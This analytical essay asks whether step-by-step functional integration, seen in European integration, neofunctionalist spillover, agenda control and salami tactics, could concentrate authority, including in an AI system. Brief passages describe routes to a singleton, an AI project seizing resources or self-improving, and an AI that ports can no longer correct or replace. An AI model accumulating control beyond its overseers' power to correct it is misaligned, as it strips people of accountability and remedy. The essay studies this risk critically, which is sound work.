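# Step-by-step functional integration as a route to concentrated AI authority

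## What would it mean for voluntary cooperation to turn into central control?

Functional integration is the joint management of particular tasks, such as coal production, postal services or payments, by parties that have not first agreed on a common government. States have practised it since the nineteenth century, mostly without trouble. One worry is that many such arrangements, each sensible and freely accepted, could add up to a central power that no participant chose or can hold to account. The same worry applies to AI, since companies and governments could let a single system coordinate one domain after another.

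Western Europe is the best-known example of step-by-step integration. In 1951 six governments put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. In 1957 they agreed on a common market for goods in general. In 1992 the members, by then twelve, agreed on a plan for a common currency, and about two decades later governments put that currency's central bank in charge of supervising the largest banks. Governments signed every treaty along the way, though nobody voted on a common currency in 1951. Scholars still disagree about whether the early steps caused the later ones and how much control the governments lost.

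Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Each step is voluntary: every participant accepts it.
2. Each step raises the pressure for another.
3. The steps accumulate in one centre.
4. That centre escapes accountability and reversal.

The political scientists Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg, whose theory is called neofunctionalism, used the word "spillover" for the way one step of integration causes the next. Pressure for the next step may come from linked tasks, from interest groups and officials, or from the central body itself. Accountability here means a duty to explain decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences.

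The first three premises can all be true while the last is false. Imagine five towns that merge their fire services, then their roads, then their planning offices, until one district council runs nearly everything. Each merger makes the next more convenient, and power becomes concentrated. But voters can still dismiss the council, courts can overrule it, and a town can leave after a referendum, so any residents who regret the mergers have the means to respond. Evidence of spillover, however good, therefore does not establish the alarming conclusion, which needs separate evidence about what happened to control.

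### Measuring authority

Showing that authority has grown requires a way to compare a body that sets postage rules with one that commands an army. The three main measures are scope, depth and independence. Scope is the number of domains an authority covers. Depth is how binding its decisions are. Independence is how free it is from control by those who delegated power to it.

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed attempt to measure such things. It scores 76 international organisations on delegation and pooling for each year from 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2010. Delegation, which corresponds roughly to independence, means handing power to bodies that states do not control, such as a secretariat with its own staff or a standing court. Pooling, which is close to depth, means joint decision-making by the states themselves. Both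 scores run from 0, where governments keep all the power, to 1.

The pooling score begins with the voting rule. A decision that each state takes alone scores 0, unanimity scores 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. Hooghe and colleagues then multiply this score by weights for how binding the decision is and whether it needs national ratification. A policy that states adopt by supermajority, that binds them only conditionally (weight 0.75) and that applies only to the states that ratify it (weight 0.5) scores 0.66 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.25. If the same policy were fully binding and needed no ratification, it would score 0.66. An organisation can therefore abolish the national veto and still have little authority over its members.

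Depth and independence are also only weakly related. Across the sample in 2010, the correlation between pooling and delegation was 0.14. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, decides by simple majority and ranks in the top tenth for pooling, but its staff of 300 mostly provides secretarial support for committees of governments. The Economic Community of West African States, by contrast, has a powerful secretariat and a court that private individuals can use, but its members have kept the national veto everywhere except in peacekeeping.

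*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) treats scope, the breadth of an organisation's policy portfolio, as a design feature that shapes delegation and pooling rather than as part of authority itself. In the four-premise argument, scope has to count separately, because a centre that takes on one domain after another gains scope even if its authority over each domain stays the same.

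The scores also provide evidence on whether authority leads to more authority. Delegation rose in 44 of the 49 organisations where its level changed. But Hooghe and colleagues found almost no association between an organisation's typical level of delegation and how much that level changed over time. They conclude that "Delegation does not appear to feed on itself." This counts against simple self-reinforcement, but it is a weak test of spillover because it compares whole organisations. It cannot show whether joint management of coal, for example, creates pressure for joint management of transport.

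The authority of international organisations also remains modest. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) coded 34 organisations from 1920 to 2013 and found that the average one exercises substantial authority in only a few of seven policy functions. States mostly keep control of policy. The European Union is an exception, with substantial influence over its members, while the Bank for International Settlements, a forum and bank for central banks, barely constrains states' sovereignty.

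These measures don't show whether members can take their powers back. Hooghe and colleagues don't include withdrawal among the decision areas they score, so a body could rate high on every measure and still be easy to leave. Reversibility therefore needs a separate test that covers both the legal right to leave and what a member would lose by leaving.

| | Scope | Depth | Independence | Reversibility |
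|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | One task, mail between countries | Moderate: common rules bind members | Low: member states decide the rules | High: a member can leave on a year's notice |
| European Central Bank | Narrow: money and the supervision of large banks | High: its interest rates take effect across the euro area | Very high: a treaty forbids it to take instructions from governments | Low: a new mandate needs a treaty change that every EU member ratifies |
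| Federal state, such as the United States | Wide: defence, taxation, trade and much else | High: federal law overrides state law | High towards the member states, though voters elect its leaders | Policies: moderate, through elections. Membership: very low, since no state may leave on its own |

The central bank covers far less than a federal government does, but within its field a dissatisfied member has fewer ways to change the bank's policy. The federal state has the most power of the three and also the most regular means of replacing the people who wield it. A low score for independence is good evidence that members control a body, but a high score doesn't settle whether they do, since a body can be independent of governments and still answer to voters or courts.

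### Separate agencies or a common centre

In the 1940s, many people who wanted lasting peace proposed starting with a constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes Albert Einstein's 1946 call for a world government with a clear-cut constitution and sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with powers over armaments.

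David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British political scientist, thought federation was the wrong place to start. In a 1943 pamphlet, he argued that it required more than was politically possible at the time and provided less than economic and social life needed, as the legal scholar Lindseth recounts in *Transatlantic Functionalism (and Its Limits)*. His alternative, functionalism, was a set of separate international agencies, each with the form and membership its task required. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public body whose work on rivers and power spanned seven states. Experts would run the agencies, no country would have an automatic right of veto, and no political authority would need to stand above the whole.

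Mitrany's scheme thus accepts any number of voluntary steps but leaves out a common centre in which they might accumulate. He had less to say about accountability. If the founding agreement had a gap, or something new was needed, all the governments concerned would have to settle it in council. A representative assembly might discuss policy but could not prescribe it. Lindseth calls him vague and even contradictory on political control, which seems fair, because an agency free of political interference cannot also refer every unforeseen question back to politicians.

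Jean Monnet, the French official behind the coal and steel plan, also worked sector by sector, but he wanted a central authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, presented the plan on 9 May 1950. According to the text in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Europe would not come about "all at once, or according to a single plan", and pooling coal and steel would be "a first step in the federation of Europe". A High Authority of independent persons would make decisions that governments had to obey, with some means of appeal. The goal of federation was therefore public from the start, which counts against the view that European governments integrated without noticing, although signing a coal and steel treaty hardly meant consenting to every later step.

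The declaration provided for only one institution, the High Authority. Paul Reuter, a law professor on Monnet's drafting team, later explained that the drafters had turned to independent individuals because there was no European parliament, government or people to build on. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments pressed for and got a Council of Ministers to supervise the High Authority politically and a Court of Justice to supervise it legally. Under the 1951 treaty, the High Authority needed the Council's unanimous agreement to act in cases the text did not foresee. Lindseth points out that this clause gave national governments control over spillover, which neofunctionalists expected to proceed largely without them. Even so, the High Authority was one of only two secretariats in Hooghe and colleagues' sample that ever took final decisions. From 1952 to 1967, it had the final say on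 its budget and on some policy.

The European Union grew out of this arrangement. The European Commission, successor to the High Authority, proposes most EU laws and checks that members apply them. In the Council, ministers from the national governments amend and adopt those laws, often by a weighted majority. The European Parliament, which citizens have elected directly since 1979, adopts most laws jointly with the Council. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and its rulings bind governments and national courts. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises their largest banks.

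### The singleton, and other ways to reach one

The extreme case of accumulation is a single authority over the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible in daily life. Because it can defeat every threat to its supremacy, even a benign singleton would be hard to reverse unless its own rules allowed its members to dissolve it. Bostrom's main fear is therefore that a bad singleton would remove two remedies that exist when one state among many adopts ruinous policies: its people can emigrate, and its rivals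 can overtake it.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is poor evidence for a voluntary route, since much of the growth came about through war. But he also thought a peaceful path was possible, in which broad support for a singleton "could gradually develop" if the world needed one to solve problems such as arms races and if people became more concerned about those problems. On that path, people come to support the singleton itself. Functional integration doesn't require such support, because someone could approve every step on its merits and still reject the final result in a vote.

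The more familiar routes involve no such consent. James Burnham, an American political theorist of the mid-twentieth century, held that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. A coup captures an existing central authority from within. In the scenario that writers on AI discuss most, one agency gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* classifies the ways an AI project might pull ahead, including self-improvement, seizure of other people's resources, and trade. Trade looks the most like functional integration, since both sides agree to each exchange. But a trading AI accumulates computing power and money, whereas a coordinating AI accumulates control over decisions that other parties used to make themselves. Conquest and coups also tend to produce identifiable victims with a reason to resist, and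 a moment when someone breaks the law. A chain of agreements may have neither, so people who watch only for a seizure of power would miss it.

### Who would hold "AI authority"

Haas and Lindberg wrote about governments, interest groups and officials, so applying their theory to AI systems goes beyond what they claimed. It also raises a difficulty that the European case did not, because "AI authority" could belong to any of three holders.

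Suppose a dozen ports let one AI system allocate berths. It does the job well, so they let it schedule customs inspections, then set congestion charges, and eventually settle disputes over delays. If the company that runs the system can change its rules while the ports can only complain, the company holds the authority. If a government can order the company to favour certain ships, the government holds it. The system itself holds authority only if neither the company nor a government can, in practice, correct or replace it.

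The remedies depend on who holds control. The ports can hold a company to its contracts, turn to regulators and perhaps switch to a rival supplier. A government answers to its own courts and voters, who offer little help to a port in another country. Both kinds of remedy can affect an AI system only through people who are still able to change it or switch it off.

Private control is less of a departure from functionalism than it may seem. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) shows that Mitrany saw international business as a model for cooperation between states, and that he became an adviser to the multinational Unilever in 1943. He expected public bodies to borrow the methods of private firms first and regulate those firms afterwards. With AI systems, public bodies would have to regulate the company before the ports could no longer manage without it.

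Formal powers are an uncertain guide to whether cooperation has become central control. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, argue that an international body's power depends on its money and staff as well as on the tasks that states delegate to it. Resources matter in the port example too. If the ports merely took the system's advice, its decisions would count as non-binding and receive the lowest weight for bindingness, 0.25, in the scoring scheme of Hooghe and colleagues. But once no port employed anyone who could draw up a berth plan, refusing the advice would mean leaving ships at anchor. This loss of competence is part of what writers on AI call gradual disempowerment. It would also leave the ports vulnerable if control of the system changed hands, for instance if a government took over the company after the ports had dismissed their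 own schedulers.

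## How is one cooperative step supposed to cause the next?

The premise that each step raises the pressure for another goes back to two books about western Europe. Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) used the Coal and Steel Community as a case study of how political communities form across national borders. Five years later, Leon Lindberg published a study of the European Economic Community, the general common market of 1957. Both men sympathised with European unification, so they welcomed a mechanism that opponents of central power would fear.

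Haas and Lindberg defined integration differently. Haas defined it as a process in which political actors in several countries "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009). He expected it to end in a new political community on top of the existing states. Lindberg left out loyalties and named no end point. He said countries integrate when they give up the wish and the ability to make policy separately, and when political actors direct their expectations to the new centre. Lindberg's version is easier to test, because it is simpler to find out where a steel company sends its lobbyists than where its directors' loyalties lie. Haas soon dropped loyalty from his definition and wrote about the transfer of authority and legitimacy instead.

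### Self-interested elites and a permissive public

Haas argued that companies, trade unions, parties and ministries supported or opposed a central body according to what they stood to gain. He denied that people with a European ideal were the main builders of the new institutions. These groups could also learn, so a trade association that had done well out of one joint policy might change what it wanted from the next.

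Mitrany had expected popular loyalties to shift, but Haas and Lindberg concentrated on elites. They thought integration needed only the general public's tolerance, which Lindberg and a co-author later called a "permissive consensus". Haas also seems to have assumed that economic growth would continue and that prosperous societies would care more about wealth than about nationalism, socialism or religion. The theory therefore relies on governments and organised groups to consent to each step, but requires only that voters do not object.

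Nobody in this account needs a long-term plan. Ministers and officials decide under deadlines, with a poor idea of the consequences, and then have to deal with the problems that result. Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, quotes Haas's summary of the coal and steel experience as integration "by indirection, by trial and error, by miscalculation". According to Haas, the main pressure for later steps came from the earlier ones rather than from outside events such as wars or changes in world trade. Everything distinctive about the theory depends on this claim, because if governments would have taken the second step anyway, the first did not cause it.

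### Three ways for one step to cause another

*The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond 2005) quotes Lindberg's formal definition of spillover. Governments act to achieve a goal, then find that they can secure it only "by taking further actions", and each of those can make yet another one necessary. *Crises and opportunities* (Pan 2015) traces the later division into functional, political and cultivated spillover to a 1991 article by the political scientist Tranholm-Mikkelsen.

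**Functional spillover** starts with a technical link between tasks. In Haas's example, a common market in coal and steel would not work without common rules for transport. Suppose a French steel mill buys German coal for 50 a tonne and pays 10 in customs duty and 15 in freight, for a total of 75. The common market abolishes the duty, and the total falls to 65. But if the railways then charge 10 more for coal that crosses the border, the mill pays 75 again. Governments that want the common market to work therefore have a reason to agree on freight rates. If they regulate only the railways, barges and lorries may also start charging more for coal that crosses the border.

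In this example, governments agree to manage a second sector jointly because they want to keep the benefits of the first agreement. The pressure does not force them to, since they could also put up with a common market that works badly, or give it up.

**Political spillover** works through people changing their minds about where to look for solutions. Haas paid most attention to interest groups. A manufacturer that sells in six countries would rather comply with one set of rules than six, so once a central body can make such rules, the manufacturer has a reason to lobby it and to press its own government for more joint policy. Haas said his chief finding was that industries that had at first opposed integration changed their attitude when they came to think a federal authority could solve their problems more easily.

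Lindberg was more interested in national civil servants. The Community's committees and working groups brought thousands of them into regular contact with one another and with the Commission's staff. He argued that this contact would socialise them into looking for solutions that everyone could accept, instead of treating each meeting as a contest between national positions. They would still represent their governments but would compromise more often and use the veto less.

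**Cultivated spillover** comes from the central body. Haas and Lindberg assumed that its employees want more powers for it and will promote further integration to get them. Lindberg expected the Commission to build ties with national officials and interest groups until they were in effect helping it pursue its aims.

The Commission could also change what governments were able to agree on. Suppose one government wants lower tariffs on machinery and another wants guaranteed sales for its farmers. If they negotiate on each subject separately, they get only what the less willing side will accept, which may be nothing. A mediator can combine the two in a single package, so that each government concedes something and gains something it values more. Haas called this "upgrading common interests", and contrasted it with bargains at the lowest common denominator. The centre then has two domains to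 look after. The mediator linked machinery and farming even though they have no technical connection in this example. Pan notes that the political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "cultivated spillover" in 1971 for links that political actors deliberately create or exaggerate.

The three pressures can reinforce one another. A freight problem gives steel companies something to complain about, and their complaints give the Commission a reason to propose new rules. There may also be more such problems as integration proceeds. Niemann and Schmitter cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's calculation that four jointly managed issues have six possible connections and eight have 28. Because *n* issues have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, doubling the number of issues more than quadruples the number of pairs. The number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of links, since many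 pairs, such as coal and postage stamps, have little to do with each other.

### From an automatic process to a menu of outcomes

At first Haas thought the process would run by itself. Moravcsik quotes him as writing that the progression from a common market to an economic union and finally to a political union "is automatic". Haas expected a political community to emerge before the end of the twelve-year transitional period in the 1957 Treaty of Rome, or by about the start of 1970.

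Integration did not proceed as neofunctionalists had forecast. In 1965 and 1966 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community by withdrawing his representatives, and governments kept their hold on the main decisions. Niemann and Schmitter think that critics have made too much of the failed forecast, because neofunctionalists had stopped assuming a fixed end state by the early 1960s. In 1963 Lindberg had already added the conditions that the central body's task must naturally expand into others and that the member states must have the will to proceed. The second condition is a large concession, because it means functional pressure alone cannot make unwilling governments integrate further.

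Haas gave up on the theory in the 1970s. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) called theories of this kind "obsolescent" and listed three assumptions that no longer matched what governments did: that integration leads to some definable set of institutions, that governments put regional partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflict, and that they decide by small, disconnected steps. He thought governments had become aware of problems that a customs union could not solve and that reached beyond the region.

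Haas's verdict of obsolescence was more limited than its reputation suggests. In *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point out that his 1975 essay on obsolescence also contained evidence that the Community's range of powers had grown. Other scholars returned to his ideas after integration revived in the 1980s. In his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas described the revised tradition as "no longer obsolescent".

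The most thorough revision came from Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter 2002) updates a model he first drafted in 1969. In this model, integration proceeds in cycles, each beginning with a crisis. Members may quarrel over who benefits, envy a partner that is doing better, run into trouble in a neighbouring policy area or suffer an outside shock. They then reconsider how many issues to manage jointly (scope) and how much authority to give the common institutions (level, which covers both depth and independence).

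| Outcome | What the members do | Scope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Give the centre new tasks and more authority | Up | Up |
| Spill-around | Set up separate specialised bodies under governments' control | Up | Same |
| Build-up | Give the centre more authority over its existing tasks | Same | Up |
| Muddle-about | Keep cooperating without repairing the institutions | Same | Same |
| Spillback | Withdraw from earlier commitments | Down | Down |
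| Encapsulation | Make marginal changes and settle into a stable routine | Same | Same |

Muddle-about and encapsulation look alike in the table because Schmitter's later texts define muddle-about loosely. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, a seminar presentation (Stumpf, 2010), describes the version from the early 1970s, in which members let regional officials discuss more subjects but reduce the officials' actual power to decide.

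Of the six, only spillover gives a single centre both more domains and more authority. Build-up concentrates power within a domain without extending it to others. Under spill-around, cooperation can grow for decades and still produce something like Mitrany's collection of separate agencies. Evidence that states cooperate on more and more subjects therefore does not by itself show that power is accumulating anywhere.

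Schmitter expects most organisations to end in encapsulation, where they provide a service without expanding their tasks or changing their members' sovereignty. He points to the hundreds or thousands of international bodies that fit this description. He thinks spillover becomes more likely once an organisation has survived its first crises and acquired rules, officials and interest groups with some influence of their own.

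Schmitter's answer to whether spillover will occur is "it depends!", and in the model it depends partly on how dissatisfied members are. Members who think they are getting a fair return see no reason for change. Moderately dissatisfied members tend to push for joint action in new areas, or for a centre with enough resources to share out the gains differently. Very dissatisfied members pull out or reduce their involvement. A crisis can therefore strengthen or weaken the centre.

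Arne Niemann has tried to specify what determines whether one step leads to the next. In his version, which he and Schmitter summarise, two forces oppose the pressures for integration. One is sovereignty-consciousness, which is opposition to handing over national powers, drawing on tradition, identity and ideology. The other consists of domestic constraints, such as coalition partners, lobbies or a country's legal system, along with differences between members that make a common rule burdensome for some of them.

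Each pressure also depends on favourable conditions. Interest groups push for joint policy when the gains are large and easy to see, and when they have had time to learn how the central institutions work. Socialisation of officials also takes time, and it is weaker when they distrust one another or when an issue becomes politically controversial. Postfunctionalism, a later theory, puts public controversy at the centre of its explanation. The Commission does best when it is internally united, has the support of interest groups or a powerful member state, and does not overreach.

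Functional spillover depends mainly on whether decision-makers find the link between two tasks compelling, and it can evidently happen even when they overestimate that link. When governments planned to abolish border checks inside the Community, they accepted that they would also need common policies on visas and asylum. Niemann and Schmitter argue that officials believed in this link more firmly than the facts warranted, since people had always been able to get across the old borders.

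People can also foresee spillover and refuse to take the first step. During the 1996–97 talks that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam, several governments saw advantages in letting the Community negotiate on trade in services. But some feared that the Commission would use this power to regulate their domestic services, and that fear helped to defeat the proposal. Niemann and Schmitter think such foresight is usually too weak to prevent a first step, because politicians care more about benefits now than about sovereignty later. Still, the case is a problem for the idea of integration by miscalculation, which works best when governments don't foresee where the first step will lead.

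### Can neofunctionalism be wrong?

Moravcsik, the leading critic of neofunctionalism, thinks these revisions ruined it as a theory. Once its supporters had allowed for spillover, spillback, spill-around and encapsulation, any event was compatible with it. He regards neofunctionalism as a loose framework of separate claims, and says it makes no sense to ask whether the whole is true or false. His best example comes from Haas's book. Haas acknowledged that the institutions of the Economic Community were less centralised than those of the Coal and Steel Community, which looks like evidence against his theory. But Haas then widened his definition of "supranational" so that any movement towards integration would count, even if it reduced central authority.

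That criticism is valid, although listing several possible outcomes is not a defect in itself. A doctor who says that a patient may recover, relapse or stay the same can turn that list into a prediction by adding that patients with a fever on the third day usually relapse. Neofunctionalists likewise need to state the conditions for each outcome before they know which one has occurred.

Pan quotes Haas as ready, in 1958, to apply his analysis to Scandinavia or to relations between Canada and the United States, but hesitant about Latin America, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Haas thought that spillover needed industrial economies, strong interest groups and parties, and constitutional democracy. When integration in Latin America stalled, he counted it as a successful prediction, though a modest one, since many people with no theory of spillover would have guessed the same.

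Schmitter also says what would refute his theory. If a regional organisation's role changed without any earlier rise in tension, the change could hardly be a response to tension. And if one of his contradictions appeared but members neither compensated for it nor looked for alternatives, his basic assumption would be false. The first test is useful, but the second is very easy to pass, since governments in difficulty nearly always look for alternatives of some kind. Schmitter also admits that cases are few and that everything tends to change at once, which makes it hard to test his hypotheses one by one.

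He is also inconsistent on the central forecast. In one passage he calls encapsulation the most probable choice in any cycle, but in another he calls spillover the most likely result after the early cycles. The two are compatible if the first is about international organisations in general, but then he needs a way to tell when the early cycles have ended without relying on spillover itself. Some of Niemann's conditions have a similar weakness. A researcher can measure in advance how much an industry stands to gain, but it is much easier to decide whether officials found a link "compelling", or whether the Commission overreached, once the result is known.

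Sandholtz and Stone Sweet offer the strongest reply to Moravcsik because they replace such judgements with things that can be counted. They derive seven predictions, five of them about quantities. More cross-border business should lead to more European rules, and more rules should lead to more cross-border business. Interest groups and court cases should multiply as the rules do, and sectors with the most cross-border business should integrate fastest. The other two predictions are that the Commission and the Court will regularly produce results that governments would not have reached on their own, and that some of these results will go against the wishes of the most powerful states.

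Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's mechanism differs a little from Haas's. Once governments remove tariffs, traders notice that national safety standards also keep their goods out, so they challenge those standards in court or lobby against them. Removing each barrier exposes another. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet report that the growth of trade, litigation and legislation fits this pattern.

Their first five predictions, however, do little to separate their theory from its main rival, Moravcsik's liberal intergovernmentalism, which holds that governments integrate through deliberate bargains in response to outside economic pressures. If trade grows for outside reasons and governments respond with common rules, the rules will still be densest where trade is heaviest. Only the predictions about unwanted results divide the two theories sharply, and here Sandholtz and Stone Sweet turn the charge of unfalsifiability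 against Moravcsik. He holds that governments sometimes give a court real independence so that others will trust their promises. He can then treat the court's obedience as government control and its defiance as the independence governments wanted, so no ruling could count against his theory.

The 1958 version of neofunctionalism made a clear prediction that turned out to be wrong. The revised version contains testable claims about particular links, groups and institutions, but it is too imprecise to predict where a whole chain of steps will end. Anyone who applies it to a new case should say beforehand which tasks are linked, who will notice the links, and how they will respond.

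### What would count as evidence

Pan reports a procedure that Niemann devised for testing whether functional spillover explains a step. The researcher identifies an original goal, shows that it depends on action in a second domain, and checks how important the goal was and whether any other means would have achieved it. In the coal example, spillover would be a good explanation if freight charges had cancelled the gains from free trade, if ministers had argued for common transport rules for that reason, and if no simpler remedy, such as a ban on border surcharges, would have been enough.

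The order of events can also support the theory. If the theory is right, groups that had opposed joint policy in the second domain should change sides after the first step, and for reasons connected with it. If the central body mattered, the final agreement should contain things that no government had proposed and that some had resisted. As Moravcsik observes, the involvement of an energetic Commission official is weak evidence, since governments may already have been willing to accept what the official was promoting.

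Several observations would count against spillover. If countries outside the arrangement took the same step at the same time, a common outside cause would be more likely. If governments' aims stayed the same for decades, as Moravcsik believes they largely did, integration had not taught them to want more of it. A plan for the second step that predates the first would suggest that the sequence was designed, though people who wanted the whole sequence might still have relied on spillover to bring reluctant partners along. If spillover were at work, closely linked sectors should also integrate before loosely linked ones. That is a problem for Haas, who expected progress in transport and atomic energy, where plans soon stalled while the general common market went ahead.

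## Can steps that each win agreement lead to a result that nobody wanted?

Haas and Lindberg tried to explain why governments take one step after another, which leaves open whether the governments are better off at the end. Even if every member accepts every step, the series may leave some members worse off than they were at the start. A member that accepts a step shows only that it prefers the step to the alternatives it has at that moment, and those may be worse than the ones it had at the start.

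### A losing chain under unanimity

Suppose a country values its independence at 100. Its neighbours propose a joint customs service, and it joins because it expects membership to be worth 104. The service turns out to be incomplete. Smugglers bring goods in through whichever border is weakest, so membership is worth only 97. By then the country has dismissed its own customs officers and its firms depend on open borders, so leaving would be worth 95. The members then consider a common border police force that would raise the value of membership to 99, and the country agrees to it.

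The police force costs more than anyone expected, and the value of membership falls to 94. The value of leaving falls to 90, because the country now has no border guards of its own either. A common tax to pay for the force would raise the value of membership to 96, so the country agrees again.

| Proposal | Value if accepted | Value of staying put | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint customs service | 104 (expected) | 100 | Not yet a member |
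| Common border police | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Common tax | 96 | 94 | 90 |

The country has never chosen a lower number over a higher one, yet it ends up 4 below where it began. If all the members have the same numbers, they vote unanimously every time and all regret the outcome.

A participant's fallback is what it would have if it refused the next step or left. Here the fallback drops from 100 to 97 and then to 94, and each proposal only has to beat the current figure. The loss is also easy to overlook. An official who assessed each proposal separately would record gains of 4, 2 and 2, totaling 8, but would miss the falls between decisions, from 104 to 97 and from 99 to 94.

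The chain breaks if leaving stays worth 100. The country would then leave when membership fell to 97, even if offered 99 to stay. The chain also breaks if the country foresees the final 96, because it would refuse to join. A country that worked this out only at the second decision should stay at 97, provided the half-built arrangement would not get worse.

Partial foresight may not prevent an unwanted result. If the country thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of ending at 96 and a 60 per cent chance of keeping 104, joining is worth 100.8 on average, so it joins. It would also join at any other probability of the bad outcome below one half. Members may later regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it.

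The example must also assume that the members cannot undo the arrangement. If dissolving it would give each of them 100 again, members who all regretted the result would agree to do so, and the harm would be brief. They must therefore be unable to recover the old position even together, perhaps because rebuilding the customs houses costs too much, or unable to coordinate a joint departure. Members are locked in when leaving or reversing the arrangement would make them worse off than staying, even if they regret joining.

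### Majorities that vote in a circle

Under majority rule, a chain of approved steps can end badly even if no option changes in value. Suppose three voters rank four policies as follows, and x is the current policy.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | y | x | w | z |
| Voter 2 | z | y | x | w |
| Voter 3 | x | w | z | y |

Voters 1 and 2 vote to replace x with y. Voters 2 and 3 then vote to replace y with z, and voters 1 and 3 vote to replace z with w. The voters have moved from x to w, although all three prefer x to w.

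Each voter lost one of the three votes. If the rule had been unanimity, voter 3 would have vetoed the first change. A series of unanimous votes among options of fixed value can't produce this result, because every change would have to leave each voter at least as well off. In the customs example, falling values made the loss possible.

The result also depends on who controls the agenda, which means choosing which options come to a vote, in what order, and when the voting stops. In a direct vote, x would beat w by three to nothing, so w survives only if nobody can propose a return to x. For the same reason, someone who wanted w could never have got it by proposing it at the start.

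Foresight helps here too. If the voters know the whole order of votes in advance, voter 2 can see that a victory for z will lead to w, which voter 2 likes least. Voter 2 therefore supports y against z, and y then beats w by two votes to one. Voter 3 still gets their last choice, but the group avoids w, which everyone considers worse than x.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that circles like this are a general feature of majority voting. When voters disagree about a single quantity, such as the size of a common budget, and each prefers figures closer to a personal favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. With two or more quantities there is usually no such winner, and McKelvey (1976) examined that case in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a short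 explanation of the proof, states that without such a winner all policies belong to one cycle, so a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extends the result to a much wider range of preferences. The extension requires only that voters' preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region of the policy space. The right agenda can then reach virtually any point, "even Pareto dominated points", which, like w, are worse than an available alternative for somebody and better for nobody.

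The theorem establishes that a path exists, but not that anyone will follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that moving a vote towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, and concluded that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere near the centre. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered votes on one issue at a time. If voters' views on each issue don't depend on the others, every such vote settles on the middle voter's favourite and the circling stops. An agenda-setter who can combine issues, as Haas expected a skilful Commission to do, can influence the result far more than one who must take them separately.

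### Small decisions that nobody adds up

Taking issues separately has its own danger, which the American economist Alfred Kahn called the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his argument that when a hundred consumers each make a small choice, the combined result may be one large change in the market that the same consumers would have voted against. Kahn thought consumers could be victims of "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

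Suppose each of a hundred villagers saves 3 a week by shopping at an out-of-town supermarket, and each would pay 5 a week to keep the village shop open. They all go to the supermarket, the shop closes, and each is 2 a week worse off. Even a villager who knows the shop will close still gains 3 a week by going to the supermarket, because one person's purchases can't keep the shop open. The villagers need a way to decide together, such as a subscription that takes effect only if enough of them sign.

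Governments that vote on one subject at a time can make the same mistake. Suppose three governments decide by majority on joint policies for fishing, railways and farming. Each policy gives two governments a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different loser each time. All three policies pass by two votes to one. Each government gains 2 and loses 3 in total, so all of them would have been better off with none of the policies.

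Each policy still has a majority behind it, so repealing them one by one would not work, but a proposal to repeal all three together would pass unanimously. In this case, a vote on the whole package protects the members, although the freedom to put packages together also gives an agenda-setter more ways to reach a bad result. The result depends on whether members ever get to compare the package with the position they started from.

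### Concessions that weaken the side that makes them

In the customs example, leaving became less attractive by accident. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied what happens when one side can exploit such a change. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory. Each round, state 1 announces a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War eliminates one of them, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so giving up land reduces state 2's chance of winning a later war.

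State 1 demands as much as it can without provoking a war. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and state 1's extra demand in each round is *c*(1 − *δ*)². Here *c* is the cost of war to state 2, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one.

Suppose the whole territory yields 1 per round, war costs state 2 the same amount, and *δ* is 0.9. Holding half the territory for ever is then worth 5 to state 2. Going to war is worth 4, because it offers an even chance of winning everything, worth 10, at a cost of 1. State 1 can take an extra hundredth of the territory, because accepting that loss is also worth exactly 4 to state 2. The same calculation applies in the next round, and after 50 rounds state 2 no longer exists. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he takes from the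 economist Thomas Schelling.

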